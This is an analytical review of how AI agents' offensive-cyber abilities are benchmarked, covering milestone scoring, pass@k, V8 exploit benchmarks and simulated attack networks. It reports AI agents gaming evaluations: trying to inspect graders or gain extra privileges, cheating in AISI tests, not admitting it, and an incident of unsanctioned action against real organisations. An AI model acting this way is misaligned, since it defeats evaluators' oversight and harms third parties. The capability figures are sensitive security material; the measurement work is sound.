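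Testers multiply the success rates of single steps mainly because complete successes can be too rare to count. An agent that passes each of ten steps half the time finishes about one run in a thousand, so a tester would need about a thousand full runs, on average, to see one success. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method, which requires less testing. The tester prepares the state that the agent would have reached before each step, runs the agent from there repeatedly and multiplies the success rates.

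### When the prediction and the result differ

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked such predictions on ten tasks involving programming, logic and mathematics. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. When a run counted only if the agent gave every intermediate answer in the prescribed order, the observed success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one task. When only the final answer counted, the observed rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

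Højmark and colleagues attribute the difference to alternative routes, which are also common in attacks. In the invented company, the agent might find the password in the website's files and never need administrator rights. Multiplying the success probabilities of the four planned actions leaves out such routes, so an agent can exceed the prediction without being especially good at chaining.

Differences between targets can have the same effect. Suppose that an agent passes each of three steps every time on half of the targets and 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80% per step, which again predicts about 0.51. The true rate is

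(1 + 0.6³) / 2 ≈ 0.61

because the successes cluster on the same targets. The tester can avoid this particular error by multiplying the rates for each target before averaging, but some shared causes vary from run to run. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, describe an extreme case, in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a run succeeds. If the factor is favourable half the time, two steps that each pass at 50% give a chain that also passes at 50%, although the product is 25%.

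An observed rate below the prediction is more relevant to memory and planning. The chain rule requires each step's success rate in runs where the agent reached that step by itself, while the milestone method measures the success rate from a prepared state. The prepared state may include a summary containing the password. An agent that got there by itself has a context full of scan results and may have lost the password. It may also have crashed a service or used up most of its budget, neither of which is a failure of memory.

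Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that tests from prepared states cannot show whether those states resemble the ones an agent reaches alone. One remedy, used by Højmark and colleagues, is to start each test from one of the agent's own runs that passed the previous milestone. To measure lost information directly, a tester could restore the machines from such a run and give the agent its own history in one condition and a clean set of notes in another. The difference in success rates would estimate how much the agent loses by relying on its own record.

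An agent may also have everything it needs but not try hard enough. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same kind of comparison to measure this. In one of its tasks, an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The test first measures how well the agent estimates heights when that is its only task, then uses the result to predict how well it could build towers. A score below that prediction counts as a failure to make full use of its abilities. An attack agent that stopped scanning too early would fall short in much the same way as one that forgot what its scans had found, and the two could be told apart only from the record of the run.

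All of these comparisons need step scores that are probabilities. *PentestEval* (2025) scores six stages of a penetration test separately, and two of them, deciding on an attack and generating an exploit, average about 0.25. If these scores were probabilities, the success rate for the whole test would be at most 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.06. Two fully autonomous agents finished 3% and 6% of the time, but an automated version of PentestGPT, an earlier system, finished 31% of the time. An average stage score may not be the chance that a particular system passes that stage, so the match for the two weaker agents may be a coincidence.

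### Retries and targets that cannot be reset

Retries raise the chance of finishing, by an amount that depends on what a failure costs. Take the ten steps at 0.90 again. If the agent may retry each step once from where it stands, and the attempts are independent, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the chain about 90% of the time. If a failure at any step instead sends it back to the beginning, and it gets one more try at the whole chain, it finishes in

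1 − (1 − 0.35)² ≈ 0.58

of cases.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues work out this difference for rare successes. Let a chain have k steps, each with a small probability p of success per attempt, and let the agent make B attempts in total. If every failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row, and such a streak can begin at about B different points. If it keeps its progress, any k successes among the B attempts will do, and there are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose them. The probabilities of finishing are therefore roughly

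B × pᵏ with a full reset, and (B × p)ᵏ / k! with progress kept.

The paper applies the model to a published test in which an agent failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task. If failures erase all progress, the forty failures support that conclusion for up to 169 further attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, the same failures support it for only ten. These figures assume that there is no alternative route and that no shared cause links the attempts.

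Most attacks fall somewhere between a full reset and full retention. Forgetting a password acts as a partial reset, because the agent has to repeat work that the target never undid. Better memory should therefore matter most when the agent has many attempts and would otherwise keep repeating the same work.

The usual score for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, estimate it for each task from n runs, of which c succeeded, and then average over the tasks:

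pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 12 runs and 3 successes, pass@1 is 0.25, while pass@3 is

1 − 84/220 ≈ 0.62.

The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable, so each has to start from the same state. This is realistic for what Wei and colleagues call non-stateful environments, which the attacker can reset or copy, such as a program on the attacker's own computer. Yu and colleagues create the same condition artificially by destroying and rebuilding the target before every run, so that access left over from one run can't help the next.

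A live network is stateful, meaning it keeps the effects of earlier actions. Failed logins may lock an account, and a failed exploit may lead defenders to block the attacker's address. If the first failure closes the only route, the chance of success in three attempts is still 0.25, not 0.62. Wei and colleagues therefore allow only one attempt, k = 1, in stateful environments. The agent can still try different actions within that attempt, but the effects of each action remain.

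The error grows if a tester multiplies pass@k scores along a chain. A step that succeeds half the time has a pass@3 of 0.875, and ten such steps give 0.875¹⁰ ≈ 0.26. The agent would have that chance of completing the chain only if it could restore a saved copy of the network before each attempt at a step. With three attempts at the whole chain, each from the beginning, its chance would be about 0.003.

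Pass@k can also underestimate what an attacker could achieve. In the basic procedure that Wei and colleagues describe, the agent starts every attempt with an empty memory, whereas a real attacker would learn from the last failure. When they had the model rewrite its instructions after each failed attempt, it did better than with the same number of independent attempts. Because the attempts were no longer interchangeable, the pass@k formula didn't apply, so the researchers recorded whether any attempt had succeeded.

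A chain can include both kinds of environment. If the company's website runs on publicly available software, an attacker can install a copy and practise the exploit many times before using it once on the real site. Pass@k is then a reasonable score for developing the exploit, and a single-attempt score is right for the rest of the attack.

### What counts as progress

A final score doesn't show where an agent stopped, so many benchmarks add a checklist of subtasks. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, object that such lists often reward activity. An agent can complete the subtask "web enumeration" by searching a website for pages, whether or not it learns anything useful or applies it later. The next step has a piece of information as its precondition, and a search that finds nothing doesn't meet it.

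They use eleven milestones instead. Nine form a sequence, from identifying the machines and services on the network, through finding and exploiting a flaw, to controlling a machine as administrator. The other two, moving to another machine and obtaining credentials or private data, can come at different points. The researchers compare each run with the known solution by hand to decide which milestones it reached. Shao and colleagues apply a similar principle in their task, where a checkpoint counts only if the evidence for it appears in something the agent has seen, such as a command's output.

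Milestones show where agents stop. Without human help, PentestGPT rarely got beyond the first milestone, while PentestAgent got as far as obtaining an exploit but never ran one successfully. But the milestones have to suit the target. Most of the 120 test targets contained a single vulnerable application and may have offered no way to gain higher privileges or reach another machine. A low score on the last four milestones is therefore weak evidence about an agent's ability to chain exploits.

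Milestones also don't directly measure links. An agent may reach two milestones without using anything from the first to achieve the second. In the CHAINAGENT study, Wang and colleagues score the components of a chain and the links between them separately. Component recall is the share of the known components leading to the attacker's goal that a system finds. Link recall counts only links for which the system has found both ends, so a missed component isn't penalized again.

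Using the same language model on 15 web applications, their system found 129 of 307 components (42%), and Codex, a general coding agent, found 77 (25%). Their system also identified 185 links between components, 4.4 times Codex's 42. Most of that advantage came from finding more components, which gave it about 3.2 times as many links to identify (223 to Codex's 70). It also identified a larger share of the links available to it, 83%, which is about 1.4 times Codex's 60%.

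The two abilities don't always improve together. With a different model, Qwen-3.8-Flash, Codex found 115 components, 50% more, but recognised only 40% of the available links. A score based on components alone would have shown a clear improvement.

The known components came from documented flaws and from what the tested systems had reported, so these percentages exclude any component found in neither source. The systems also worked from source code and didn't carry out the attacks. A system got credit for a link if it recognised that one flaw provides what another needs, without having to obtain a password from a running target and retain it until it was needed.

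## Single-vulnerability benchmarks scored by stage

In a test built around one known vulnerability, the agent only has to turn the flaw into a working exploit. The test leaves out most of an attack, including exploring the network and finding the flaw.

Even a single exploit for a large, well-defended program can be a small chain, because people build it in stages. *ExploitBench*, published in May 2026, scores those stages separately.

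### Five stages of one exploit

The benchmark targets V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Any website can send V8 hostile code, so V8 keeps that code's data in a sandbox, an isolated area of memory meant to limit the damage when an attacker exploits a flaw. The benchmark uses 41 V8 bugs that the developers have already fixed. For each one, the agent receives the vulnerable source code, the patch, a short description of the bug and the usual tools for building and debugging V8. It doesn't receive an example exploit, and V8's defences stay on.

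The researchers check for 16 capabilities, which they call flags, in five tiers:

| Stage | What the agent has to demonstrate | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the flaw | Its input makes V8 run the faulty code | 2 |
| Triggering the flaw | The vulnerable version misbehaves and the fixed version does not | 3 |
| Control inside the sandbox | It can read or change V8's data in ways that no web page should | 4 |
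| Access outside the sandbox | It can locate, read or change memory that the sandbox should protect | 5 |
| Taking over the program | It can redirect the program and run code of its own | 2 |

An agent can earn flags in any order and keeps each one until the end of the run. In one run, Anthropic's Mythos Preview gained some control inside the sandbox before it caused the crash that counts as triggering the bug. The agent can also demonstrate each capability in a separate file, so the lower tiers don't test whether it can combine them. The flag for running its own code does test this, because it requires an exploit in which all the parts work together.

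To reach the flaw, a model mostly needs to read the patch, and many patches include a test that demonstrates a basic capability. Differences between models are informative only at the later stages.

### Where the models stopped

Nine models attempted every bug three times, with a limit of 300 turns per attempt. A turn is one round of reasoning and tool use. In the main condition all nine ran in the same simple loop, while other conditions added reminders during the run or, for GPT-5.5, used OpenAI's own coding tool. The table gives the number of bugs on which at least one of the three attempts in the main condition reached each stage:

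| Model | Reached the flaw | Triggered it | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
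| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 bugs. None of the eight public models did this with any of the bugs, although GPT-5.5 redirected the program using one.

Dividing each count by the one before it gives a rough success rate for each transition. For Mythos Preview, the rates are

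37/41 ≈ 0.90, 35/37 ≈ 0.95, 21/35 = 0.60 and 18/21 ≈ 0.86.

Adding up the eight public models gives 322, 135, 54, 2 and 0, so their rates are

135/322 ≈ 0.42, 54/135 = 0.40, 2/54 ≈ 0.04 and 0/2 = 0.

These rates are approximate because some bugs counted at one stage don't count at the stage before. For example, the checks for triggering tend to miss bugs that make V8 compute a wrong result without crashing.

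*ExploitBench* reports that four public models stall between triggering a bug and gaining control inside the sandbox, and that the other four stall at leaving the sandbox. The counts support this. But the paper also gives Mythos Preview's rate for leaving the sandbox as "essentially 1", which its own table contradicts. The researchers considered only the 21 bugs on which the model had already got outside, so the rate was almost bound to be near 1. Among all 35 bugs on which the model had control inside the sandbox, the rate is 60%, the lowest of its four. Of the 99 individual attempts that gained control inside the sandbox, only 41 got outside, or 41%.

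So Mythos Preview, like the better public models, is weakest at leaving the sandbox, but it succeeds there much more often than they do. If it had left the sandbox on all 35 bugs and kept the same success rate afterward, it would have run its own code on about 30. If it had instead succeeded every time it reached the last step, the total would have risen only from 18 to 21.

Forgetting earlier findings seems unlikely to explain most of the agents' failures, but only a comparison with added memory could settle this. The main condition had no context management, so the loop neither summarised nor removed earlier text, though it did cut each command's output to 2,000 characters. At about four characters per token, 300 outputs of that length come to roughly 150,000 tokens, which many current context windows can hold. The model's own writing and turns with several commands add to this total, so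 some runs may have come close to the limit. Agents could also save notes to files.

The researchers also note that the public models stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, and conclude that insufficient reasoning ability held these models back more than the turn limit did. The limit of 300 turns may have mattered more for Mythos Preview. Its attempts that escaped the sandbox took an average of 206 turns to get out, and others may still have been making progress when they hit the limit.

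Scoring only the best of three attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. On the 18 bugs where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it succeeded in a median of two attempts out of three. Still, repeated attempts are realistic, since an attacker can practise on a private copy of V8.

### Pass or fail on 898 targets

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is much broader but scores agents more coarsely. Of its 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 and 193 involve the Linux kernel. The agent starts with an input that triggers the flaw, but by default it doesn't see the patch. To succeed, it has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to retrieve a secret string. It gets one two-hour attempt, and in the main test the researchers switched off the standard defences.

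Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%), GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%) and GPT-5.4 solved 54. None of the other four models solved more than 15. Most of the models ran in their own developer's scaffold, so the scores reflect the model and scaffold together.

The score doesn't show how far Mythos Preview got on the 741 tasks it failed. Some models failed partly for reasons other than lack of skill. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 often stopped early because it judged the flaw impossible to exploit. That judgment may sometimes have been right, because Wang and colleagues don't have a working exploit for every task.

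Another experiment comes closer to measuring stages. The researchers reran the tasks that each model had solved, this time with the standard defences on. The flaw is the same, but the agent must also get past the defences, which adds steps to the chain. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. Some of that drop is probably due to chance, because an agent that succeeds once doesn't always succeed again. A second run with the defences still off would have shown how much of the drop was chance.

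### Turns, minutes and dollars

Every test has to stop the agent at some point, and the choice of limit can reorder the models. *ExploitBench* gives enough data to compare three possible limits for the models that most often gained control inside the sandbox, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The turns and minutes are averages up to that point, over the attempts that reached it, while the cost is for a whole attempt:

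| Model | Turns | Minutes | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 139 | 76 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 155 | 119 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 161 | 64 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 172 | 60 | $35 |

Mythos Preview comes first by turns, third by time and last by cost. Sonnet 4.6 comes last by turns and first by time. These rankings are imprecise because the times vary a lot between attempts and the Mythos averages include bugs where the other models never got this far.

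The benchmark limits turns on the grounds that a money limit penalises models with high prices and a time limit penalises models whose provider happens to be slow that day. The evidence cited is ExploitGym, where the average number of model calls per task under the same two-hour limit differed about eightfold between models, from 54 for Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. But Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, so the time limit had little effect on its total. Opus 4.7 made 3.8 calls per minute and GPT-5.4 made 4.3. Across all seven models in ExploitGym, the rate ranged from 2.1 to 5.4 calls per minute, a real difference in speed but much smaller than eightfold.

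A turn also doesn't represent the same amount of work for every model. The amount of text models wrote per turn varied about threefold, and the instructions encouraged them to issue several commands at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of a newer model, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on a set of recent V8 bugs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. OpenAI attributes the low score to the 300-turn limit and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

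Longer time limits can also widen the gap between models. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all of its roughly 15 successes in the first 30 minutes. Mythos Preview kept adding successes well after the second hour, so much of the difference between them would not have appeared in a half-hour test.

A time limit cuts off the last stages of a chain first. In the V8 runs where Mythos Preview got outside the sandbox, it took about 125 minutes on average to do so, which is longer than ExploitGym's standard attempt. A tight limit can therefore lower the score for the complete chain while leaving the scores for early steps almost unchanged, the same pattern that an agent bad at linking steps would produce.

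### Checking that a success is real

An agent may pass a test without having the ability the test measures, so *ExploitBench* relies on automatic checks rather than the agent's claims. To test whether an agent can read protected memory, for example, the grader places a random number there and requires the agent to return it. The grader repeats this three times with a different memory layout, and the agent gets credit only if it succeeds every time.

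The researchers also searched for shortcuts in the records of 615 main-condition runs, a little over half of the 1,107 expected from nine models making three attempts at each of 41 bugs. They found 429 submissions with fixed memory addresses, which stop working when the memory layout changes. In another 19 cases, agents had tried to inspect the grader or gain extra privileges on the test machine. Neither these attempts nor the fixed-address submissions earned credit.

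Checks of this kind show that the agent has a capability but not which flaw it used. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but only 157 and 120 of those runs, respectively, used the intended flaw. In most of the other runs, the agent had found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. This route is just as good for an attacker, and arguably more impressive. However, these runs provide little evidence of how dangerous the intended flaw is, and the other route may have had fewer stages.

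Wang and colleagues leave this decision to two AI judges that read the record of each run, and human reviewers settle disagreements. On 58 runs that experts had labelled, the GPT-5.5 judge matched every label. The Claude Opus 4.6 judge matched 56 and wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used an unrelated bug. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's runs. At the same error rate, about five of its 157 successes would be false, too few to change the ranking.

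It also matters who runs the test. The ExploitBench paper gives Anthropic's role as providing credits to use its models, with no involvement in the measurements. But Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, an article published by Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models itself and gave the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. These accounts don't fit together. (The article also credits Mythos Preview with code execution on 21 bugs, a figure that combines the main condition with the one that added reminders.)

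Agents break the rules often enough that testers have to check for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) searched its own cyber tests for actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden, and published the results in July 2026 as *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, GPT-5.4. AISI's rates are lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others.

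The models also didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, so an agent's own account of a run is poor evidence. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. In a test scored only at the end, a successful shortcut could earn an agent credit for a whole chain without completing any of the steps. Cheating can also affect more than the score. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents in a routine cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

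### Newer models

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that in the spring of 2026, many older cyber benchmarks were nearly saturated, while ExploitBench and ExploitGym could still separate the leading models. ExploitBench could do so only until September, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this score combines five attempts per bug. Since code execution is one of the 16 flags, a perfect score means Astra achieved it on all 41 bugs. In May, Mythos Preview had achieved it on 18 bugs within three attempts.

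OpenAI suspects the score is too high because the model learned about old vulnerabilities during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the bug it was given, recalled a different documented bug and used it to run its own code. The automatic checks confirmed a real capability, but the benchmark has no judge like ExploitGym's to determine which flaw the agent used.

OpenAI used the set of recent V8 bugs to address this problem. It contains 20 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, far below 100%, but recall of old bugs may not explain the whole difference. The newer test measures only code execution, includes official releases of Chrome, and contains some bugs that may not allow code execution at all.

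Models still have more room to improve on ExploitGym. OpenAI reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a revised version with 869 tasks and no internet access. OpenAI also replaced the time limit with a token limit, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, covers the same two OpenAI models on both single skills and longer attacks. The models differed little on many of the single-skill challenges, where both were strong. On ten long scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. If a scenario required ten equally hard steps, success rates of about 95% and 88% per step would produce that gap.

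## Simulated networks that require many linked steps

A cyber range is an isolated simulated network for practising or testing attacks. An agent has to decide which machines are worth attacking, reach some of them through machines it already controls, and use what it finds on one to get into another. Tests of a single known flaw involve none of these steps, so a model can do well on them and still make no progress in a network.

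Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which covers models available up to November 2025, describes agents that wrote correct commands and proposed sensible next checks but didn't keep an overall picture of the target. Irregular names three weaknesses: planning over thousands of interactions, keeping track of the network as the context window fills, and changing course after a dead end. Memory and replanning are meant to help with these problems. The article doesn't measure how often each weakness caused a failure, but range results from 2026 are more detailed.

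### 156 machines, 43 of them on a route

The web track of *AgentCyberRange*, published in June 2026, contains 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications. Of these, 18 were unknown to the public when the researchers found them, 56 were already public, and the researchers planted the other 36. The network track has eight ranges with 156 machines in total. (Researchers have also tested agents on GOAD, a public test network, and on the networks in Incalmo's benchmark.)

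In each range, the agent starts from one or more entry points and has to take over as many machines as it can. Only 43 of the 156 machines lie on an intended attack route, with three to six of these in each range, and the other 113 are decoys or supporting services. Each range is divided into several subnetworks with few machines connecting them, so the agent can't scan everything from outside.

In some of the ranges, attackers can also lose what they have already gained, which early attack graphs assumed never happens. Some machines restart during the test, antivirus software deletes the attacker's files, and in some ranges an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to noisy scans or repeated failed logins. An agent's notes can become wrong in such a network, the weakness Simon and colleagues expected in their running record.

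The researchers tested six systems, each a model paired with a scaffold. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 ran in Claude Code. Qwen 3.7 Max and Kimi K2.6 ran in their developers' own scaffolds. Because each model ran in only one scaffold, the main results can't show how much a scaffold improves a model's performance. Each system attempted every range three times, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt.

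An agent proves it controls a machine by leaving a file there, in some cases in a folder that only an administrator can write to. Finding a password earns no credit until the agent uses it to take over a machine. The score is the share of target machines taken over. The best score starting from an entry point alone, 31.7%, is therefore not the chance of completing an attack.

The published percentages fit a total of 41 targets, slightly fewer than the 43 machines on the routes. If so, GPT-5.5's 31.7% is 13 targets per run, or about 1.6 per range. The other five systems averaged between 5.7% and 15.0%, which is less than one target per range. Their scores depend largely on whether they got past the entrance, so the scores are weak evidence about chaining.

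### Three levels of information

The researchers repeated the test with two levels of hints. One added the network's layout, meaning its subnetworks and the machines that connect them. The other also added specific weaknesses. The table gives the average share of targets over three runs:

| System | Entry point only | With layout | With layout and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
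| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

Giving the agents the layout made almost no difference. GPT-5.5's gain of 0.8 percentage points is one extra target across three runs combined, and three of the other systems did slightly worse. Either the agents could easily work out the layout on their own, or they were failing because of problems that knowing the layout wouldn't fix.

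Listing the weaknesses in the opening prompt helped every system, but it is hard to say why. These hints identify the vulnerable machines, so the agent no longer has to sort them from the decoys. They also identify the flaw on each machine, and some reveal where to find a leaked password. Because they stay in the prompt, they may also work as notes that the agent didn't have to write. GPT-5.5's gain of nearly 14 points over the layout alone could come from any of these. Marking only the decoys would have tested the first explanation separately.

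The hints don't move the agent forward through the network either. It still has to take over the first machine before it can try the second, so if it fails early, its ability on later machines goes untested. Even with all the hints, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the targets. The score doesn't show whether it lacked the skill for those targets or never reached them.

On the web track, GPT-5.5 found 16.1% of the flaws unaided, 32.1% when told which pages were vulnerable, and 33.0% when also told the type of flaw. The web hint marks the vulnerable pages, but the network map doesn't mark the vulnerable machines, so these results don't show that location matters on websites but not in networks.

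### Flaws and passwords that agents never reached

GPT-5.5 also did worse on web flaws that took longer to reach, detecting 35% of those two interactions from the starting page and 11% of those six away. "Depth" here means the number of actions within one application, such as logging in or placing an order, not how far a machine is inside a network.

The decline is about what the multiplication of step probabilities would produce if GPT-5.5 lost a quarter of its chances at each extra interaction:

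0.35 × 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.11

Deeper flaws may also be harder to exploit once found, so the calculation doesn't prove that reaching them is the problem. But the researchers read the failed runs and found that most failed because the agents explored too little and stayed on the obvious pages. Agents also did much better when told which pages were vulnerable, which supports this explanation.

The network track had a similar problem. In one range, agents took over a company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically. The wiki contained a way into the company's code repository, where the code would have revealed a weakness in another application. None of the six systems got that far when starting with only the entry point.

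A better memory wouldn't have helped here because the agents never reached what Shao and colleagues call exposure, though the failure looks like poor use of information. A planner might help if it made the agent predict, after each takeover, what the new machine was likely to contain. The researchers also found that agents spent many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness, which was also more a problem of choosing actions than of remembering information.

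*AgentCyberRange* then tested PentestGPT v2, an agent made for penetration testing, on the unsolved cases with the same budget. It also failed, again without searching systematically for passwords. The paper concludes that specialised orchestration alone doesn't overcome the main bottlenecks. That conclusion is rather strong for a test on cases chosen because every other system had failed them. PentestGPT v2 could have raised the average score across all eight ranges considerably and still failed these cases.

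GPT-5.5 did link steps elsewhere. In one range, it found an administrator's password in a database, used it on a machine in the next subnetwork, and later compromised a machine in a third. It didn't compromise the final machine because it didn't obtain that machine's credentials. So the model can carry information from one machine to another, but not dependably.

### Variation, refusals and the clock

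Repeated runs of the same system often had different results. GPT-5.5 took control of an average of 13 targets per run, but 18 different targets across its three runs. With all the hints, the figures were 19 and 28. On the web track, it found 31 flaws in three runs, but only 17 of them more than once. In one range, it failed to exploit a service with a ready-made exploit, but succeeded in another attempt by writing its own.

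For a test of scaffold uplift, this variation is a serious problem. Qwen 3.7 Max scored 19.5% on the ranges in a single attempt and 13.0% on average over three. If the single attempt was one of those three, the other two averaged

(3 × 13.0 − 19.5) / 2 ≈ 9.8%

or half as much. A researcher who ran this system once with extra memory and once without could have seen the score double, or halve, when the memory did nothing.

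Refusals also make Opus 4.7's score uncertain. The model declined to continue in 12 runs for safety reasons, and the researchers excluded those runs from its score. There were 24 runs at each information level, 72 in total, but the same note about 12 refusals accompanies both the entry-point results and the results for all levels, so it is unclear how many refusals occurred in the entry-point condition. If all 12 did, the 15.0% score is based on only 12 runs, and counting the refusals as failures would reduce it to about 7.5%. Excluding refusals is reasonable when measuring what a model can do, but it is misleading if the model refuses more often on some ranges than on others, because the remaining runs are then unrepresentative.

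The two-hour limit probably affected the systems unequally. From the entry point alone, GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes per range and GPT-5.5 averaged 85, so many of GLM-5.1's runs must have ended at or near the limit.

### The UK institute's two ranges

AISI has published results for only two ranges, but it gives agents far more room to work. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system and has seven steps, according to the blog monkfrom.earth.

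Agents start with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens per run. Neither range has active defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. The scores therefore apply to small, poorly defended networks with a deliberately placed attack route.

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and GPT-5.5 followed later in April. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that it averaged about 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported three completions by GPT-5.5 and added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber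 Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Reported (2026) | Model | Average steps of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| April | GPT-5.5 | about 22 | 2 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | not given | 3 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | not given | 6 of 10 |
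| July | GLM-5.2 | 11 | not given |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| July | Strongest US models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

In April, no model had completed Cooling Tower. The earlier Mythos checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so its failure did not show that it was weak with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts in May.

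Both checkpoints are called Mythos Preview, which can confuse comparisons with other models. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 matches the earlier checkpoint but completed the attack half as often as the newer one. Epoch AI reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's abilities because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of benchmarks.

With ten attempts per version, even a doubling in completed attempts could be due to chance. If two versions of a model were equally good and completed nine of 20 attempts between them, a split at least as uneven as three and six would occur about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, a range that the earlier one had not finished, which makes a real improvement more likely.

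AISI's blog lists no post on new range scores from August to 26 October 2026. The closest result from a laboratory is for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Irregular, which tested the model with OpenAI, reports that it succeeded at least once on nine of ten long attack scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before. These scenarios are private and differ from AISI's ranges, so the scores can't be added to the table.

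### Budgets and time horizons

A budget of 100 million tokens can contain less than 100 million tokens of new information, because the count may include earlier text that the agent loop resends in every round. If so, 500 rounds with an average context of 200,000 tokens would use the whole budget. How much an agent has to remember over a run depends on how quickly new text arrives, which the token total doesn't measure.

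The token budget still has a large effect on the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. In April, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

AISI uses a separate set of tasks to estimate cyber time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, here 80%, where length is the time a human expert would need. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

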